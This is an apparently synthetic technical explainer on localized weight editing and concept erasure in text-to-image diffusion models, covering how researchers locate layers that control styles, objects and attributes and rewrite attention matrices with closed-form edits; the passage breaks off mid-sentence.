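# Localized model editing for controllable and safer image generators

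## How a text-to-image model works and where it can be changed

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned images from the web, and the models can generate images that people object to, including nudity, violence, imitations of a living artist's style and likenesses of real people. They also reproduce the biases of their training images. Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers look for ways to modify existing ones.

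A localized edit changes a small, chosen part of a trained model, such as a few layers or a set of neurons, and leaves the rest as it was. Some edits permanently change the model's stored parameters, called weights, while others act only when the model runs. Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen thing, style, person or kind of content. The target concept is whatever the edit should remove or change, and a retained concept is anything it should leave alone. Much of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify.

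### From a prompt to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. The design has three trained parts, and a prompt such as "a café terrace in the style of Van Gogh" passes through them in turn.

The text encoder runs first, splitting the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turning each token into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. For any prompt, this encoder outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each.

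The second part, the denoising network, does the drawing, though not on pixels. During training an autoencoder compresses each image $x$ into a smaller array $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called a latent, and the network works on latents only. If the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 image becomes a 64 by 64 grid, which makes both training and generation far cheaper. The training procedure then spoils the latent with random noise:

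$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $t$ is the time step, and $\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ rises, so that at the last step almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives the noisy latent, the step and the prompt's vectors $c$, and it learns to predict the noise by minimising

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

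where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over training images, captions, noise samples and time steps.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the program removes part of it, typically for about 50 steps. The composition is settled in the early steps and the detail in the later ones. The third part, the decoder half of the autoencoder, then turns the clean latent into pixels.

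In Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL, the denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, puts the original Stable Diffusion's U-Net at about 860 million parameters and its text encoder at 123 million. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) counts 70 layers in the U-Net and 12 blocks in the text encoder, so there are many places to make an edit. Stable Diffusion XL has more, because its U-Net is three times as large and it adds a second text encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). If an edit changes only one of the encoders, a prompt can still influence the image through the other.

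### Classifier-free guidance

A network trained on this loss tends to follow prompts only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the procedure replaces the prompt with an empty one at random, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without text. At each generation step the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

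$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values make the images follow the prompt more closely but vary less.

The bracketed difference is the model's estimate of what the prompt adds to the picture, so replacing $c$ with a target concept gives a direction towards that concept. Several erasure methods train or steer the model in the opposite direction.

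### Cross-attention

The prompt's vectors enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, write the operation in a form that later editing methods share. For each token $i$ with text vector $c_i$, the layer computes a key and a value:

$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i$$

$W_k$ and $W_v$ are weight matrices that belong to that layer. Each position $j$ in the image supplies a query $q_j = W_q f_j$, where $f_j$ is the vector of image features at that position and $W_q$ is a third matrix. The layer compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix the values:

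$$A_{ji} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. $A_{ji}$ measures how strongly token $i$ acts on position $j$, and $o_j$ is the text information that position receives. A word's key roughly determines where in the image the word acts, and its value determines what it contributes there. For example, if the query from a patch of night sky closely matches the key for "Gogh", the value vector for "Gogh" dominates the output at that patch, and later layers can use it to produce swirling brushwork.

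$W_k$ and $W_v$ are convenient to edit because they take only text vectors as input, and those vectors stay the same through all the denoising steps. Changing what $W_v$ returns for "Van Gogh" therefore affects every image whose prompt contains the name. Both matrices are also linear maps, so a single formula can compute a new version without training.

### Diffusion transformers and rectified flow

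Newer models differ from this design in ways that affect editing. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image use a diffusion transformer, a denoising network built from attention blocks instead of the U-Net's convolutions. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also use a different training scheme, rectified flow.

Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, describe both changes for Stable Diffusion 3. Rectified flow mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Along that line the latent changes at the constant rate $\epsilon - z_0$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict this velocity:

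$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - z_0)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity back to a clean latent. A perfectly straight path would need only one step, but the network predicts an average over all the images that could have produced a given noisy latent, so the path bends and the program takes several steps. Straight training paths also do not automatically improve image quality. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulations, and plain rectified flow ranked below an older noise-prediction scheme. The best variant was a rectified flow that trained more often on the intermediate time steps, where prediction is hardest.

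The path of the text changes more than the loss does. Stable Diffusion 3 cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token, and joins the image tokens and the text tokens into one sequence. *TIDE* (2026) gives the resulting keys as

$$K = \big[\,X_{\text{text}} W_K^{\text{text}}\,;\; X_{\text{img}} W_K^{\text{img}}\,\big]$$

where $X_{\text{text}}$ and $X_{\text{img}}$ hold the text and image vectors and the semicolon means that one list follows the other. Queries and values have the same form. Every token can now draw on every other, so the image influences the text representation as well as the reverse. FLUX.1 goes a step further. According to *ReFlex* (2025), its first 19 layers keep separate matrices for text and image, and the remaining 38 use the same matrices for both.

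An edit designed for cross-attention therefore does not transfer directly to FLUX.1. The early layers have a text-only matrix, but after the first block its inputs contain information from the image and vary from one denoising step to the next. In the later layers, changing the key matrix also changes how the model processes image tokens. The prompt also affects the image outside the attention layers' text tokens. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how FLUX.1 combines a single summary vector of the whole prompt with the time step and uses the result to rescale the activity inside its blocks. Blocking one word's tokens in the attention layers does not remove that word's influence on the summary vector.

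*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further difficulty with the text encoder. FLUX.1 relies on T5, a language model that represents whole sentences better than single words. The paper reports that the three nearest neighbours of "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Such neighbours are unreliable for methods that pick synonyms or related concepts by comparing word vectors, although the test covers isolated words and does not show that FLUX.1 misreads full prompts. Fan and colleagues also tried the simplest edit, setting the attention to the target word's tokens to zero. It worked on plain prompts but failed on misspellings such as "Nikke", which still produced the Nike brand.

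They conclude that adapting the older methods directly is infeasible. Adaptation with changes is possible, and *GEM* (2026) ran three older methods on FLUX.1 after choosing new matrices for some of them to train. It left out two others, Receler and STEREO, because the methods or their code did not work on FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3, and it found only two erasure methods already available for FLUX.1. Diffusion transformers also differ from one another. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) note in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* that PixArt-α still takes in its prompt through cross-attention. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore need to be retested on each newer design before anyone relies on them there.

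### Where unwanted output can be stopped

A developer can intervene at several points between the training data and the finished image. The earliest is filtering the data, which has effects that are hard to predict. Gandikota and colleagues cite cases in which removing some undesired content exposed other undesired content or introduced new biases. Once the model is in use, a prompt filter can refuse a request and an output filter can withhold a finished image. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, for example, returns a black image when it detects something unsafe.

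The model itself lies between those ends. An intervention on its internal activity changes the computation as it runs but leaves the weights unchanged. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, which computes an extra noise prediction for a list of unwanted themes at each step and steers the image away from it. A weight edit instead changes the stored parameters once and needs no extra computation at generation time.

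Both approaches assume that a concept occupies a part of the model that an editor can separate from the rest. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, call this the disentanglement hypothesis and require only that it hold partially. If the model uses mostly the same components for "Van Gogh" and "Monet", an editor cannot remove one without damaging the other, wherever they make the edit.

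Weight edits are of particular interest for open-weight models because users control the filters. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check every prompt and image. Once the weights are public, the filter is a separate piece of code on the user's machine, and Gandikota and colleagues point out that users can easily disable it. Schramowski and colleagues saw something similar on the website Lexica, which generated images that they knew Stable Diffusion's checker would withhold. An edit to the weights is part of the model file and cannot simply be switched off, though a user can still retrain the model or go back to an unedited copy.

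### What a successful edit must do

An edit has to meet four requirements. It must remove the target concept, so that a prompt naming the concept no longer produces it. It must preserve the model's other concepts, including those most like the target, and the general quality of its images. It must also work on prompts that use synonyms, misspellings or descriptions instead of the concept's name. Finally, the concept should not return when someone later fine-tunes the model, whether to recover it or for an unrelated purpose.

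*MACE* (2024) tests the first three together. After erasing one of ten object classes, it measures how often a classifier still recognises that class, how often the classifier recognises the other nine, and how often it finds the erased object when the prompt uses one of three synonyms. It combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. An edit that scored a perfect 1 on removal and on synonyms but only 0.1 on the other classes would receive 0.25, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary average.

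Simple tests of this kind can make a method look better than it is. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark with 13 measures, applied harder tests to five erasure methods and found that they performed poorly on indirect descriptions of the target and on retained concepts that look like it. Some methods also had more gender and ethnicity bias than the original model.

The clearest definition of durability comes from work on language models. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) retrains the edited model on text about the erased concept, excluding any passage that answers the test questions, and then asks those questions again. If the model can once more answer them correctly, the knowledge was probably still in its weights after the edit. The equivalent test for an image generator is to fine-tune the edited model and check whether it produces the concept again.

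### The measures in use

CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is the similarity between the two vectors, often multiplied by 100. Researchers take a low score against the target's name as a sign that the edit removed the target, and a high score on ordinary captions as a sign that the model still follows prompts. Gandikota and colleagues measured a score of 31.32 for unedited Stable Diffusion on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. CLIP score is weaker on artistic style, so Zarei and colleagues switched to a dedicated style descriptor.

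FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A recognition network extracts features from both sets, and FID is the distance between the two feature distributions, so lower is better. The same unedited Stable Diffusion scored 14.49. FID does not always match human judgement. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion raised FID from 14.43 to 18.76, yet about 64% of users in a study rated those images as good as the originals or better. Because FID is computed over a large set of images, it can also barely change when the model can no longer generate a single neighbouring concept.

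Classifier accuracy, the most direct check, measures how often an image classifier finds a concept in images generated from prompts that name it. The result depends on the classifier and the threshold. For nudity, most studies use a detector called NudeNet, but Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, whereas *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), working on FLUX.1, counted exposed body parts detected with confidence above 0.6. Nudity rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

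Many safety tests take their prompts from I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues published alongside Safe Latent Diffusion. They searched Lexica's archive of real Stable Diffusion prompts using 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. This gave them 4,703 distinct prompts. They generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked them with NudeNet and Q16, a broader detector of inappropriate images. At least one detector flagged 39% of the images overall, and between 34% and 52% in each category. An automatic text rating classed only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a list of forbidden words would have let most of them through.

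Q16 tends to flag too many images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate its false-positive rate at roughly 9%. The detectors flagged the same share of images under the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, so a score near that level may mean that little inappropriate content remains. The prompts also come from users of one early model, so a low rate on a newer model could reflect either a safer model or prompts that suit it poorly.

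## Finding the layers that control a visual concept

Editing only a few layers can work only if those layers matter for the target concept, so the editor first has to find them. One approach is to interfere with the model as it runs and check whether the image changes. Another is to measure how much a word adds to the image at each layer. These methods can identify different layers in the same model, and some don't work on newer models.

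### Causal tracing

Causal tracing began as a way to find where language models keep facts, and Basu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023. For a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the procedure is:

1. Generate the image normally and store the activity of every layer.
2. Generate it again after adding random noise to the word embedding (the initial vectors) of "Van Gogh". The style disappears.
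3. Repeat the noisy run, but at every denoising step replace one layer's activity with the activity stored from the normal run.
4. Do the same for each of the other layers in turn.

A layer is causal for the style if restoring that layer alone brings the style back. The size of the effect is

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a)=\Big|\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(x_a^{\text{restored}},c\big)-\mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(x^{\text{corrupted}},c\big)\Big|$$

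where $a$ is the restored layer, $c$ is the original caption and AIE stands for average indirect effect. The second term is the same for every layer, so in practice the first term alone ranks them. To set a cutoff, people judged the restored images for ten prompts per attribute. The lowest average CLIP score among the layers that passed became the threshold for that attribute.

Basu and colleagues ran the test on 1,344 captions covering objects, artistic styles, colours and actions. They also wrote captions about viewpoint and the number of objects, but excluded them because the unedited model often generated these incorrectly, and tracing cannot locate an ability that the model lacks.

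In the U-Net, the causal layers were scattered and differed between attributes. More of them were in the half that enlarges the image than in the half that shrinks it. Restoring the first self-attention layer (a layer in which image positions exchange information with one another) brought back a style but not an object, a colour or an action. Restoring a convolutional block in the shrinking half brought back objects. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, but restoring the one in the middle of the network brought back actions.

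The text encoder gave a much simpler result. For every attribute tested, only the first self-attention layer restored the concept, and only at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder, showed the same pattern. In language models, by contrast, Meng and colleagues had traced facts to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. A single location makes editing easier, and Diff-QuickFix, a closed-form edit by the group that ran these tests, changes only this layer.

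In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on Stable Diffusion XL and on DeepFloyd IF, a U-Net model that uses T5 as its text encoder. The simple result did not carry over, as neither model had a single causal state in its text encoder. Only about 5% of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net were causal, and they found no strong causal layer in DeepFloyd's.

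They suggest that the single causal state appears only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. In Stable Diffusion XL, restoring a layer in one encoder may not be enough while the other still supplies corrupted text. In T5, every token can draw on tokens both before and after it, so information about the subject may not collect at the subject's last token. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments compared whole models and did not test either factor separately.

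### LocoGen

The same 2024 paper introduced LocoGen, which gives a different prompt to a few neighbouring cross-attention layers while the rest receive the original. Suppose the original prompt is "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and the replacement is "a painting". If the house loses its swirling brushwork when only two layers receive the replacement, those two layers control the style.

Testing every possible combination would take too long. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, which allow 54,740 different sets of three. LocoGen considers only adjacent layers, which leaves 68 sets. (Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net also has 70 layers, but that figure counts all types, and only 16 of them are cross-attention.) For $M$ cross-attention layers and a window of $m$ layers, the search runs as follows:

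1. Collect $N$ prompts $T_i$ that contain the attribute, and write a matching prompt without it for each.
2. Place the window at layer $j$. Layers $j$ to $j+m-1$ receive the replacement prompt and all the others receive the original.
3. Generate an image $I_{i,j}$ for each prompt, and average the CLIP scores against the original prompts.
4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat, until it has covered all $M-m+1$ positions.
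5. Choose the position with the lowest average:

$$j^*=\arg\min_j\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(T_i,\,I_{i,j}\big)$$

For facts, such as who is president of the United States, the replacement prompt names the correct person. The program then scores the images against that prompt and chooses the position with the highest average score.

The window should be as narrow as possible, so the search looks for the smallest $m$ that passes a chosen CLIP threshold. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the score for Van Gogh's style stopped falling once the window covered two layers. The search then tried similar proportions of the network in the other models. The first layer of the best window was:

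| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | varies by prompt | 6 (British monarch), 12 (US president) |

The windows were two layers wide in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney and three in DeepFloyd. The paper gives widths of both two and three layers for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and both three and five for Stable Diffusion XL.

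OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator. Its layers that control a visual concept are in the same place as those in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that location depends more on architecture than on training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so OpenJourney may have inherited the locations. Separating the two explanations would require training the same architecture from scratch on two different datasets.

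DeepFloyd is the clearest failure. In the other four models, one window of layers served a whole category, so an editor who had located "Van Gogh" could expect to find "Monet" in the same layers. In DeepFloyd, the windows for the two painters were four layers apart. LocoGen can still find a window for each prompt, but the editor must search again for every concept. Even at the right layers, LocoEdit, the group's closed-form edit, produced meaningless images.

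The 2024 paper also reports a human check in which five people compared 132 pairs of images from the four models other than DeepFloyd, rating from 1 to 5 how far the attribute had changed. Any rating above 1 counted as confirmation, which is a low bar, and 92.58% of cases met it. The share of ratings that were a full 5 was 59% for facts, 39% for objects and 14% for style, so swapping the prompt at the located layers usually weakened an artist's style without removing it completely. The study used only about ten different prompts.

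### Why tracing and LocoGen disagree about cross-attention

In 2023 the group concluded that cross-attention layers were mostly not causal, but in 2024 it controlled styles, objects and facts through those same layers. Despite the apparent contradiction, both results can be correct because the experiments start from opposite conditions.

Causal tracing corrupts the prompt for every layer, then restores one layer's normal activity. In Stable Diffusion, restoring a single cross-attention layer recovers only that layer's contribution, while the other 15 still receive the corrupted prompt. LocoGen starts with an intact prompt and changes the text that reaches a few layers. Two layers can be necessary for Van Gogh's style even if neither could produce it alone, so restoring one layer at a time can miss them.

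Basu and colleagues describe this as the difference between an indirect and a direct effect. Tracing measures how much of a word's influence on the image passes through a layer's activity, while LocoGen measures how the image changes when the text input to certain layers changes. The term "direct" is looser here than in causal statistics, because all the later layers still react to the altered layers' output.

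The order of the layers also helps to explain the result. A convolutional block in the U-Net adds its own computation to its input, so its output includes what earlier cross-attention layers added, and restoring the block restores those additions too. In one of their 2023 tests, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire caption with noise at every cross-attention layer after a restored convolutional block. The missing object still returned because it was already represented in the restored activity.

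The first self-attention layer is an even clearer case because it runs before the first cross-attention layer, so at each denoising step it acts before any text has entered the U-Net. Any sign of Van Gogh in its activity must come from the partly finished image from previous steps. Restoring that activity at every step carries parts of the normal image into the corrupted run. This can bring back the style, but it does not show that the layer's weights contain knowledge of Van Gogh.

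Causal tracing therefore finds layers whose activity carries a concept, while LocoGen finds layers through which the prompt introduces it. Someone planning to change key and value matrices needs to know where the prompt introduces the concept. However, LocoGen searches only cross-attention, so even when it succeeds, other parts of the network may also be able to generate the concept.

### Swapping prompts in joint attention

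LocoGen relies on every cross-attention layer receiving the same text vectors, which doesn't happen in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. Inserting the text encoder's output partway through either network would give a block the wrong kind of input.

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, solved this by copying text keys and values from a separate run. They first generate an image from the replacement prompt and save the text keys and values at every attention layer. Then, while generating from the original prompt, they overwrite one layer's text keys and values with those saved at the same layer, leaving the image keys and values unchanged. The layer therefore receives text that has gone through the right number of blocks.

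They used the method to find the layers that control written words in an image, such as the message on a road sign. Words suit this search because a character-recognition program can read the text in the image and check it exactly. Layers 55, 56 and 57 had the strongest effect in Stable Diffusion XL, layer 17 of 22 in DeepFloyd, and layer 10 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. The selected layers held less than 1% of each model's parameters.

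Staniszewski and colleagues also tested whether those layers affect anything else by giving them a prompt with a different word and a different scene, such as a paper letter instead of a road sign. In Stable Diffusion XL, the match with the new word rose from 0.206 to 0.331 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The match with the original scene barely changed, from 0.727 to 0.724, so the layers took almost nothing from the new prompt except the word.

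In DeepFloyd, the layers that control written words are thus the same across prompts, even though the layers that control styles and facts vary. Whether a search finds the controlling layers may depend on the kind of content as well as the model's design. Written words are also a narrow category, and the layers that control them do not necessarily control nudity or a person's face.

### Attention contribution

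Swapping methods need a new set of images for every layer or window they test. Zarei and colleagues instead calculate how much a word contributes at each block of a diffusion transformer during ordinary generation. An attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their results. With the symbols used earlier for cross-attention, the contribution of text token $i$ to image position $j$ is

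$$\mathrm{cont}_{ji}=\left\lVert\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{h}_{ji}\,W_o^{h}\,v_i^{h}\right\rVert_2$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, the superscript $h$ marks the terms for a single head, and $W_o^{h}$ is the matrix that converts that head's output back into image features. The formula gives the length of the vector that the token adds at that position.

Attention weights alone don't fully measure how much a word changes the image features. If two words receive the same attention in a head but one has a converted value vector ten times as long, that word changes the features ten times as much. Two heads can also change the features in opposite directions, and these changes can cancel when summed.

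To locate a concept such as Batman, the program generates images from many prompts that name him and measures how much his tokens contribute in each block, averaged over all image positions, prompts and random seeds. It then ranks the blocks by this average and selects the top $K$. A large contribution does not prove that a block controls the concept, so Zarei and colleagues check the ranking by giving the selected blocks a neutral prompt, with "a character" in place of "the Batman". In PixArt-α, they change the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, they run both prompts and copy the text activations from one run to the other, much as Staniszewski and colleagues do.

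They built a prompt collection called LocK (Localization of Knowledge) for this work, with six categories:

| Category | Target concepts | Neutral replacement | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic style | 1,108 | a painting | 55,400 |
| Copyrighted characters | 31 | a character | 1,550 |
| Unsafe content | 50 | a person | 1,500 |
| Celebrities | 30 | a person | 1,350 |
| Landmarks | 20 | a place | 600 |
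| Animals | 40 | an animal | 2,000 |

The list of artists comes from WikiArt, and GPT-4o generated the other lists. About 89% of the prompts concern style, so they support much firmer conclusions about painters than about nudity or violence.

The three models tested differed considerably in how widely they spread concepts across their blocks. SANA, which has 10 blocks, concentrated most concepts in a narrow group of them. PixArt-α, with 28, spread them more widely, although a few blocks repeatedly ranked highly. In FLUX, with 57, the result depended on the category. Replacing the prompt at just two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Animals were much harder to suppress than characters, celebrities or landmarks, which suggests that FLUX handles them across more of the network.

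The number of blocks needed also varied between concepts in the same category. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to suppress about 80% of the artists, but Picasso typically needed six to eight, and Van Gogh about twelve, nearly half the network. An edit limited to four blocks could therefore work for most artists but fail on Van Gogh, the most common example in papers on style removal.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that simple, abstract styles occupy fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. For instance, removing Patrick Caulfield's flat shapes took fewer blocks than removing Monet's brushwork. The evidence is thin because they relied on asking GPT-4o whether the groups of artists showed a pattern. A convincing test would have people rate the styles without knowing how many blocks each one needed.

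The method is fast, but it does not always pick the most effective blocks. On PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues compared it with a direct search through all 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks. The best window lowered a style-similarity score by 0.0812, while the six blocks with the highest attention contributions lowered it by 0.0700. The method achieved about 86% of the effect with roughly one twenty-eighth of the computation. It also cannot determine how many blocks a concept needs, so the editor still has to try different values of $K$ and inspect the images.

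The choice of $K$ affects how local the findings are. The heatmaps comparing the three models use the top 40% of blocks, about 23 in FLUX. A block that often appears in such a large group tends to matter, but the concept may still be spread across much of the model.

### Causal tests on newer transformers

A block can also matter without receiving much directly from the text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairFlow*, found an example when they traced gender and race in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They paired prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race, and generated both from the same starting noise. During the early part of generation, they copied one layer's image activity from the second run into the first. The score for layer $l$ was

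$$C(l)=1-\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x_l^{\text{patched}},\,x^{\text{target}}\big)$$

where LPIPS measures how different two images look, so a high score means that copying the layer made the first picture resemble the second.

FLUX.1-dev had sharp peaks at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. Stable Diffusion 3 had less distinct peaks, and Chen and colleagues chose layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22, a quarter of its 24 layers. "Sparse" therefore describes the chosen layers better in FLUX.1-dev. LPIPS compares whole pictures, so a layer can score well by copying pose or layout along with gender. This may partly explain the high score of FLUX.1-dev's layer 2, which Chen and colleagues associate with coarse structure.

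Chen and colleagues also calculated a text-to-image score much like attention contribution, multiplying the attention to a word by the length of its value vector. Layer 18 scored highest in FLUX.1-dev, which agrees with the tracing. Attention scores alone would miss layer 26, which showed little attention activity even though copying it changed the picture substantially. They suspect that the feed-forward layers process the attribute there.

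*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also identifies layer 18 of FLUX.1 as the one that writes hair curliness, facial expression and season into the image. If both papers count from zero, layer 18 is the last of the 19 blocks that keep separate matrices for text and image. The agreement is encouraging because the two papers studied different attributes, though neither tested removing an artist's style or nudity.

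*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* also reports that ranking activity by size can mislead. At block 18, a few image patches had activity about a hundred times larger than the median, but they did not carry the concept and were in nearly the same places whichever attribute the prompt named. To avoid fitting to them, the paper leaves out the 1% of patches with the largest activity, about 41 of 4,096.

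Layers with different roles may also work in sequence, which a ranking cannot show. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces chains of interpretable features from one layer to the next in diffusion transformers and tests them by intervention. Some of these chains allowed changes to object placement, style and composition that altering a single feature could not achieve. For a concept that depends on such a chain, the most useful location to identify may be a path through several layers.

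### Details that the prompt leaves open

Most of these methods change a word in the prompt and observe the effect, so they are less informative about details the prompt never mentions, such as the gender of "a person". In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied such details in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated many images from "a photo of a person", recorded every layer's activity during generation, and used a classifier to label the gender in each finished image. They then trained a linear probe for each layer and time step, which is a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activity.

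Probes on self-attention layers generally predicted gender better than probes on cross-attention layers, with the best results near the middle of the U-Net. This makes sense because cross-attention brings in information from the prompt, and the prompt doesn't specify gender. Gender instead depends on the starting noise and the developing image. LocoGen would miss these layers because it searches only cross-attention.

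A good probe shows that a layer's activity contains the attribute, but not that the layer controls it. Zaleska and colleagues therefore also pushed the activity of two to four selected self-attention layers towards the less common outcome. On their measure, the gap between the model's gender mix and an even one fell from 0.564 to 0.087. DiffLens, an older method that works on the middle block of the U-Net, reduced it to 0.046. The selected layers influence gender, but they are not the only effective place to change it.

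In joint-attention models, text and image are less clearly separated. Chen and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3 occupation prompts that named no gender or race, and compared the model's internal text vectors with those from prompts that named the stereotyped gender or race. Early in generation, the neutral vectors moved towards the stereotyped ones. The developing image had influenced the model's representation of the prompt, which could then reinforce the stereotype in later layers. Correcting the text encoder's output would not by itself prevent this, because the shift happens after the text has entered the denoising network.

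## Rewriting attention weights with a single formula

Once the layers are chosen, an editor can compute new key and value matrices for them directly. Both matrices are linear maps, so finding the best replacements is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to a set of points, and takes only seconds. However, changing a linear map's output for one text vector also changes its output for similar ones. Most later work on these edits tries to limit this side effect.

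### The least-squares edit

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) brought this approach to image generators with TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), a method meant to correct a model's assumptions rather than erase concepts. For example, Stable Diffusion draws red roses when the prompt doesn't mention a colour, and TIME can make it draw blue ones instead.

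The editor supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs the vectors for each word that appears in both prompts, such as "roses". It discards the vector for "blue", but the text encoder has already mixed some of that word's meaning into the destination prompt's vector for "roses".

Let $c_i$ be a source vector, $c_i^*$ its partner from the destination prompt, and $W_{\text{old}}$ the key or value matrix of one layer. The new matrix $W$ should give $c_i$ the output that $c_i^*$ used to receive, $v_i^* = W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*$. TIME therefore minimises

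$$\sum_i \lVert W c_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

The first term measures how far the source vectors still are from their new outputs. The second adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily those changes count. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$2\sum_i (W c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + 2\lambda\,(W - W_{\text{old}}) = 0$$

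Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the closed-form edit:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W_{\text{old}} + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists for any positive $\lambda$. Each layer's problem is separate, so a computer can solve them in parallel. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the key and value matrices of the 16 cross-attention layers make up 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters. Orgad and colleagues edited all these matrices in about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

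For a single source vector $c$, the formula simplifies to

$$W = W_{\text{old}} + \frac{(v^* - W_{\text{old}}\,c)\,c^\top}{\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2}$$

The output for any other text vector $x$ therefore moves in the same direction as the output for $c$, by an amount proportional to the dot product $c \cdot x$. The method's main strength is that an edit to "dog" carries over to "puppy" because their vectors overlap, but this also causes its main weakness, since the edit spills over to "cat" for the same reason.

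Orgad and colleagues tested this with 147 edits, of which they kept the 104 that the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw well. After changing "a dog" to "a green dog", for instance, they checked that puppies and bulldogs turned green while cats and wolves did not. They used CLIP to decide which description each image matched:

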